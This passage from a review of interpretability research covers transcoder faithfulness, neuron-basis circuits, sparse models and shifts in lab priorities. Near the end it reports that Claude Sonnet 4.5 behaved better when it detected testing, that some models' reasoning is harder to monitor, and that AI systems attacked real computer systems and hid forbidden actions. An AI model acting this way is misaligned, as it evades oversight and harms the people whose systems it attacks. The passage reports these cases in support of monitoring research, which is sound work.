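Olah proposes fixing this by comparing derivatives as well as outputs. In the original layer, changing the first input affects only the first output, while the memorised feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Penalising the difference between the two sets of derivatives removed the memorised feature, though it left some others slightly distorted. He calls the result very preliminary and suspects that exactly matching a real model's derivatives would be a mistake, because some of them come from superposition.

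A single-layer transcoder has to produce its own layer's output from that layer's input, which limits how far it can stray. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom, because features from earlier layers can supply a later layer's output. Lange and colleagues show the consequence in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). They built a two-layer network by hand to compute

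$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1) \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1) \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The same holds for $g$ and $h$ with $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which is 1 only when both pairs differ:

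$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, the first layer gives $e = g = 1$ and $f = h = 0$. The second layer then gives $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but its second-layer features never activated. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true. On the input above, one of these features writes $e = g = 1$ to the first layer's output and $i = 1$ to the second's. An attribution graph would therefore show two parallel effects of the inputs, with no link from $e$ and $g$ to $i$.

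If a researcher stops $e$ and $g$ from reaching the second layer, the original network computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$, but the CLT's account predicts that $i$ stays at 1. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered the actual two steps, with a second-layer feature that takes only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ as input.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

The penalty charges for active features, and a feature that is already active can write to further layers at little extra cost. In the usual version, a feature's cost depends on the length of all its decoder vectors taken together. Two vectors of length 1, one for each of two layers, have a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and not 2. With an activation of 1 and the penalty's scale also set to 1, the two options cost

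$$\text{one feature writing to both layers: } \tanh(1.41) \approx 0.89$$
$$\text{two features writing to one layer each: } 2 \times \tanh(1) \approx 1.52$$

If both options reproduce the outputs equally well, training favours the single feature, whether or not the model computes the second output from the first.

With 16 possible inputs, it is easy to give every important case its own feature. Language has far too many combinations for that, so shortcuts should be less complete in real models. Lange and colleagues looked for signs of shortcuts in GPT-2 small. Their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the answer in CLT graphs came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, contributions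 built up steadily across the model.

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same answer. In a standard software licence, Gemma continues the list "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph combines features for words about selling with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing the verb-list features changed the prediction to "selling", and these features had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features and makes the answer look purely memorised.

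The made-up licence is the best evidence that the CLT missed something, because a general verb feature should matter on text the model cannot have memorised. But it is only one case, and different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so the contrast may partly reflect differences in training. Lange and colleagues also accept that the CLT could be right about this prompt.

Zhuo and colleagues' results on Qwen also give the theory only partial support. Their best CLT activated the most features in layer 16, averaging 14.4, so it did not move most of the computation to the first layers. But layer 3 averaged 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer averaged only 0.9. Features from earlier layers supply much of the last layers' output.

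Cross-layer features shorten the graphs and avoid long chains of repeated features, in which a single missing feature stops a researcher from tracing further back. In the Copenhagen example, however, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph does not show. Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT is unfaithful on that prompt if these features also reinforce each other in the original model.

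A fix has to discourage skipped steps without losing this benefit. Lange and colleagues suggest adding a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, or letting it write only to the next few layers, but they had tested neither. Another researcher tried the separate penalties on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The clearest test of a particular claim is to block the link between two layers in the original model, as in the Boolean example, and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

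### From one prompt to all of them

Even a perfect graph would describe only one prompt and only the features active on it, but inactive features can matter too. Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits them, although their suppression is part of why Claude answers. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Finding suppressed features therefore still requires matched prompts, which attribution graphs otherwise make unnecessary.

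Reading the transcoder's virtual weights directly would avoid this dependence on a prompt, because in principle they describe how features at the same position interact on every input. But many of the large weights are meaningless. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and almost every pair has a nonzero weight. Researchers call the useless or harmful ones interference weights, and these can be large even between two features that are never active together.

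*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The strongest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which would produce "INutions". That continuation never occurs in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model make "utions" less likely.

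They scored weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the predictions, for better or worse, which they estimate as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each token's logit and the variance weights each token by its probability $p$. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3. Their scores are about 0.0002 and 0.105. The second is half as large but about 500 times as effective. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top and moved "E", which completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", to second place.

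Effectiveness only partly separates helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights were almost all helpful, but the middle of the range contained both helpful and harmful ones. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

The remaining 15% is still too much to read. Writing out every link between tokens, positions, features and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, and 15% of those is about 50 million. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average, which suggests that a better ranking would not make the list short. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness might take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, but this estimate ignores how removals interact.

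Links between features are easier to interpret when the analysis is restricted to one subject. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on sums of two numbers below 100, and most of the remaining links made sense. For example, features for an answer ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. For text in general, they tried weighting each link by how often its two features are active together. This made many links interpretable, but it also ranked some links with tiny virtual weights highly. It handled suppression poorly too, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active alongside it.

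Turner and colleagues doubt that removing interference alone will give a readable account of the whole model. They think a more promising approach is to find different units for which far fewer weights matter.

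## After attribution graphs: neuron circuits, sparse models and changed priorities, 2025 to 2026

Attribution graphs use transcoders because researchers thought a model's own neurons were too hard to interpret. Part of the evidence was that circuits made of neurons were far larger than circuits made of learned features. By 2026, a different backward pass and a different choice of neuron had closed most of that gap in size.

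### A linear backward pass

Attribution patching multiplies the change in a node's output by the gradient, which can be badly misleading where the model's response curves. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the change in output but replaced the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. If $\rho_n$ is the coefficient for node $n$, the estimate is

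$$\text{effect}(n) \approx (z_{\text{corr}} - z_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \rho_n$$

The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass treats some values recorded on the clean prompt as constants, so no gradient flows through them.

| Part of the model | What it computes | Change to the backward pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalisation | Divides the residual stream by its size | Hold the divisor constant |
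| Activation function | Multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input | Hold the factor constant |
| Attention | Mixes values from several positions according to attention weights | Hold the weights constant |
| Gate in an MLP | Multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input | Halve the gradient |

Suppose the residual stream contains only two numbers, (3, 4) on the clean prompt and (5, 0) on the corrupted one, and normalisation divides them by their length, which is 5 in both cases. The normalised values change from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), a difference of (0.4, −0.8). Holding the divisor at 5 gives the same difference, (2, −4)/5 = (0.4, −0.8). The ordinary gradient ignores the part of the change that points along the clean vector (3, 4) and gives (0.64, −0.48). Nanda had blamed this effect for attribution patching's poor results on the residual stream.

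RelP's rule for activation functions is less exact. The common SiLU function multiplies its input $x$ by the sigmoid $\sigma(x)$. SiLU reaches its minimum at $x = -1.28$, where the gradient is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect from any patch. RelP instead uses the slope $\sigma(-1.28) = 0.22$. If a patch moves the input to 0, RelP correctly predicts that the output rises by 1.28 × 0.22 = 0.28. But if the patch moves the input to 2, RelP predicts a rise of only 0.71, while the actual rise is 2.04.

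Halving the gradient prevents double counting. If a gate multiplies 3 by 2, the output is 6. Each number times its own gradient is also 6, so the two scores add up to 12. With the gradient halved, they add up to 6. Without this correction, a score would double every time it passed through a gated MLP.

RelP and the local replacement model behind an attribution graph both freeze attention and normalisation. The replacement model swaps the MLPs for a trained transcoder, while RelP makes the model's own MLPs linear around one prompt. RelP therefore requires no training and leaves no reconstruction error, so its graph has no error nodes. Scoring all nodes takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

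Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. RelP improved most on attribution patching in the residual stream and the MLPs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. A high correlation means that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, although their sizes may still be wrong.

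RelP's improvement was smaller for attention outputs. This may be partly because it freezes attention, which hides any effect that runs through a later head's queries or keys. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work largely this way, by changing where the name movers attend. RelP also needs rules suited to each type of model, whereas attribution patching works on any model that has gradients.

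### Two hundred neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce independently developed nearly the same method and applied it to single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), they argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used the wrong neurons.

An MLP computes hidden values by applying a nonlinearity to each one separately. A final matrix mixes these values into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of that output vector as their neurons. One could rotate those coordinates, and adjust the weights that read them, without changing what the model computes, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. There is more reason to expect training to align concepts with individual hidden values, because the nonlinearity acts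 on each one separately.

Arora and colleagues tested both choices in Llama 3.1 8B, on the subject–verb agreement task that Marks and colleagues had used for sparse feature circuits. They scored nodes on 300 prompt pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced the rest with their mean values on 40 held-out pairs. Circuits made of hidden values (MLP activations) were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs.

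With integrated gradients, learned features still needed somewhat fewer nodes than neurons did. RelP closed that gap, with about 200 neurons giving nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Neurons also came close to learned features in two Gemma 2 models, and they still gave small circuits when scored without corrupted prompts.

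The connections between neurons are much less sparse, so a person who can inspect 200 neurons still can't inspect all the connections between them. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can have up to about 500,000 edges among them, and removed edges instead of nodes. RelP found better edges than integrated gradients, but still needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

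RelP's advantage also depends on working with small units. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method on the MIB benchmark, where the nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs. But its five CMD scores on Llama 3.1 (lower is better) add up to 0.42, slightly worse than the 0.40 for plain edge attribution patching.

### The Dallas circuit in neurons

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas study in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 50 questions, each asking for the capital of the state containing a given city, and traced each answer back from the five most likely next tokens. For Dallas, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total logits.

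From these, the researchers picked 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. The neurons fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found among Claude's learned features: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Texas group contained only two neurons.

The team tested each group of neurons by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states, as the two-step explanation predicts. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in a majority of the questions across the whole dataset.

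This is good evidence that a two-step circuit does not depend on having a transcoder. Two models, studied with different kinds of unit, showed the same intermediate step, and the interventions acted on the original Llama. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked a separate strength for each group. The diagram also leaves out the other 234 neurons, which contributed to the answer too.

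### What trained features are still for

Arora and colleagues' results undercut the claim that circuits can be small only if they are built from learned features. But a small circuit isn't necessarily readable, and the neurons' labels are often poor. The automatic description of one neuron in the agreement circuit links its positive activations to the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and its negative ones to "direct references to objects or concepts". But when the researchers read the text that activates the neuron, they found that its negative activations mark plural subjects in English, which is the property that matters for the task.

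The descriptions came from trained language models, which wrote 20 candidates for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. Working with neurons therefore avoids training a dictionary for each model, but the neurons still have to be interpreted. Arora and colleagues say the main needs are better descriptions and better ways of grouping neurons, and they developed *ADAG* partly to meet them.

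The behaviours they studied are also fairly simple. Besides agreement and capitals, they include addition, antonyms in several languages and what the model infers about its user. Lindsey and colleagues used learned features to study longer computations, such as planning a rhyme. It is unclear whether neuron circuits would be as easy to read for those.

Attention remains a problem for both approaches because RelP, like attribution graphs, freezes attention weights. Kamath and colleagues give the most detailed explanations of attention scores, which split the residual stream into learned features. MLP neurons cannot replace those features, because attention heads read the whole stream, including what other heads have written to it.

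### Training models to have small circuits

Another approach changes how the model is trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, so it can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the residual stream, and a person can follow each connection.

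The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept, from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four.

To compare circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target, with every other node frozen at its average over the training text. This is a strict form of mean ablation, because it removes even the information that all prompts for a task share.

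A node in these circuits is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one read from or write to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss on the training text. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

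1. In the first MLP, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The last token has a constant query, so the head attends to the opening mark, copies its type and predicts the matching closing mark.

This explanation accounts for the head's attention, which an attribution graph takes as given. It is also specific enough to check weight by weight. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes, and some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

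### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The core of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count. One open bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, but two among 40 give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

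Few circuits have passed such a test. The team predicted how the whole model would behave on new inputs from the mechanism, rather than by trying many prompts. However, they fully interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

### The price of sparse weights

At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, a very small number for a language model. Sparse models also use computing hardware inefficiently, so the researchers think they are unlikely to ever match the most capable models.

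The team's post, also titled *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describes the more modest goal of building a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and presents it as a complement to analyzing dense models.

Gao and colleagues also made a first attempt to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and MLP. The training objective includes reproducing the dense model's predictions even when part of the computation runs in one model and part in the other. This is stricter than matching only the final output, but the sparse model is still a trained stand-in, so it introduces replacement error. A circuit read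 directly from a sparse model has no such error, but few people would otherwise use the model it describes.

### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

Gao and colleagues assume that dense models are tangled and that training can prevent the tangling. In October 2026 the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata questioned the first assumption. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, labelled a working hypothesis, argues that neurons seemed to combine unrelated concepts mainly because of faulty architectures and weak tools, not because networks pack concepts into superposition.

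Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image model in which Cammarata, Olah and others did the first circuit research. They had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has since retrained the model on the same data and at the same size, with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and now finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had a neuron for each kind. This contradicts the prediction that the smallest versions would mix unrelated concepts the most because they run out of neurons soonest.

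Cammarata also withdraws an influential example. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in superposition. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination back out. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these uses were unrelated.

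Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one considers.

### Measurements on neurons

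In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs in each forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, so most of what neurons contribute comes from their strongest activations.

They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits that cause them and use them. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

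- Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, in the range where it is strongly active.
- Text written from the description could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The last two tests are harder. A vague description could do well on the first because random text is rarely relevant to a particular neuron. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

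### What defenders of learned features can answer

Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stored five features in two dimensions, which still shows that superposition can occur. The dispute is about how much superposition large models contain, and an image model that becomes readable after retraining doesn't settle the question for language models.

Defenders can also point out that a concept may be spread across several neurons even if each neuron is readable. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, several neurons respond to "social security", but only their combination identifies the phrase. Accurate descriptions of the individual neurons might therefore never mention "social security", whereas a learned feature could represent it in a single unit.

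The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so many neurons have to write to it along overlapping directions, regardless of what each one represents. Sparse autoencoders can split up the stream itself, and a June 2026 research update from Anthropic still called them "a valuable tool".

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire studies, notes that researchers turned to mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour, including on inputs unlike the training data. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on such inputs. This is a fair objection to neuron descriptions, but it applies equally to features learned from ordinary text.

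Arora and colleagues observe that recent work on circuits rarely compared learned features with MLP activations, and they ask that new dictionary methods do so. That request is reasonable whichever side is right about superposition. A transcoder has to be trained and adds replacement error, so to justify using one, its circuits should be clearly easier to understand than those built from the model's own neurons.

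### Google DeepMind's change of direction

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says the team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on concrete test tasks. Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and János Kramár, who had led the work on attribution patching, ACDC and AtP*, co-wrote the announcement.

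The team's first reason is that AI had advanced quickly, which created new problems and new opportunities to study them. The second is that interpretability had made "genuine partial progress", but its useful results came from a very incomplete understanding of models, and anything close to full reverse-engineering still seemed far off.

Their main example of an unproductive approach is their own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. They had judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features, and found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

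They cite an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the new approach. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0%, but partly because it could detect that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represents this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to find a circuit to do this. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the announcement, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue for simple methods where they work.

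The team says in the announcement that it is not calling ambitious reverse-engineering useless or asking others to stop. It can't rule out that such work would succeed with more time. Its argument is about where additional effort would do the most good, which depends on both how good the circuits are and how soon one expects powerful AI.

Some readers disagreed even with that. One commenter argued that nobody can plan the most important scientific discoveries around their expected benefits, and that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen the uses of theirs. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller, practical steps. Leo Gao, who led the research on weight-sparse transformers, responded in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* that circuits were becoming simpler and more rigorously faithful. He also argued that understanding a mechanism helps most when several explanations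 fit the same behaviour and other evidence can't easily separate them.

### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had introduced attribution graphs, described a similar shift on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main focus had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

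One reason is that a model's written reasoning may no longer reveal enough. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants monitoring methods that read a model's internal activations.

The team also spends more time investigating actual incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was considering when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced the decision.

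These reasons concern urgent needs, not evidence that attribution graphs describe models wrongly. Incident investigations still ask about mechanism, but an investigator may only need to know whether a model represented its surroundings as real, and can sometimes learn this without tracing every component's contribution.

Some techniques from circuit discovery are now used in other interpretability tools. Anthropic's research update for October 2026 describes the J++ lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It computes the links from those layers to the output with layer-wise relevance propagation, the same family of backward-pass rules that RelP uses. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.
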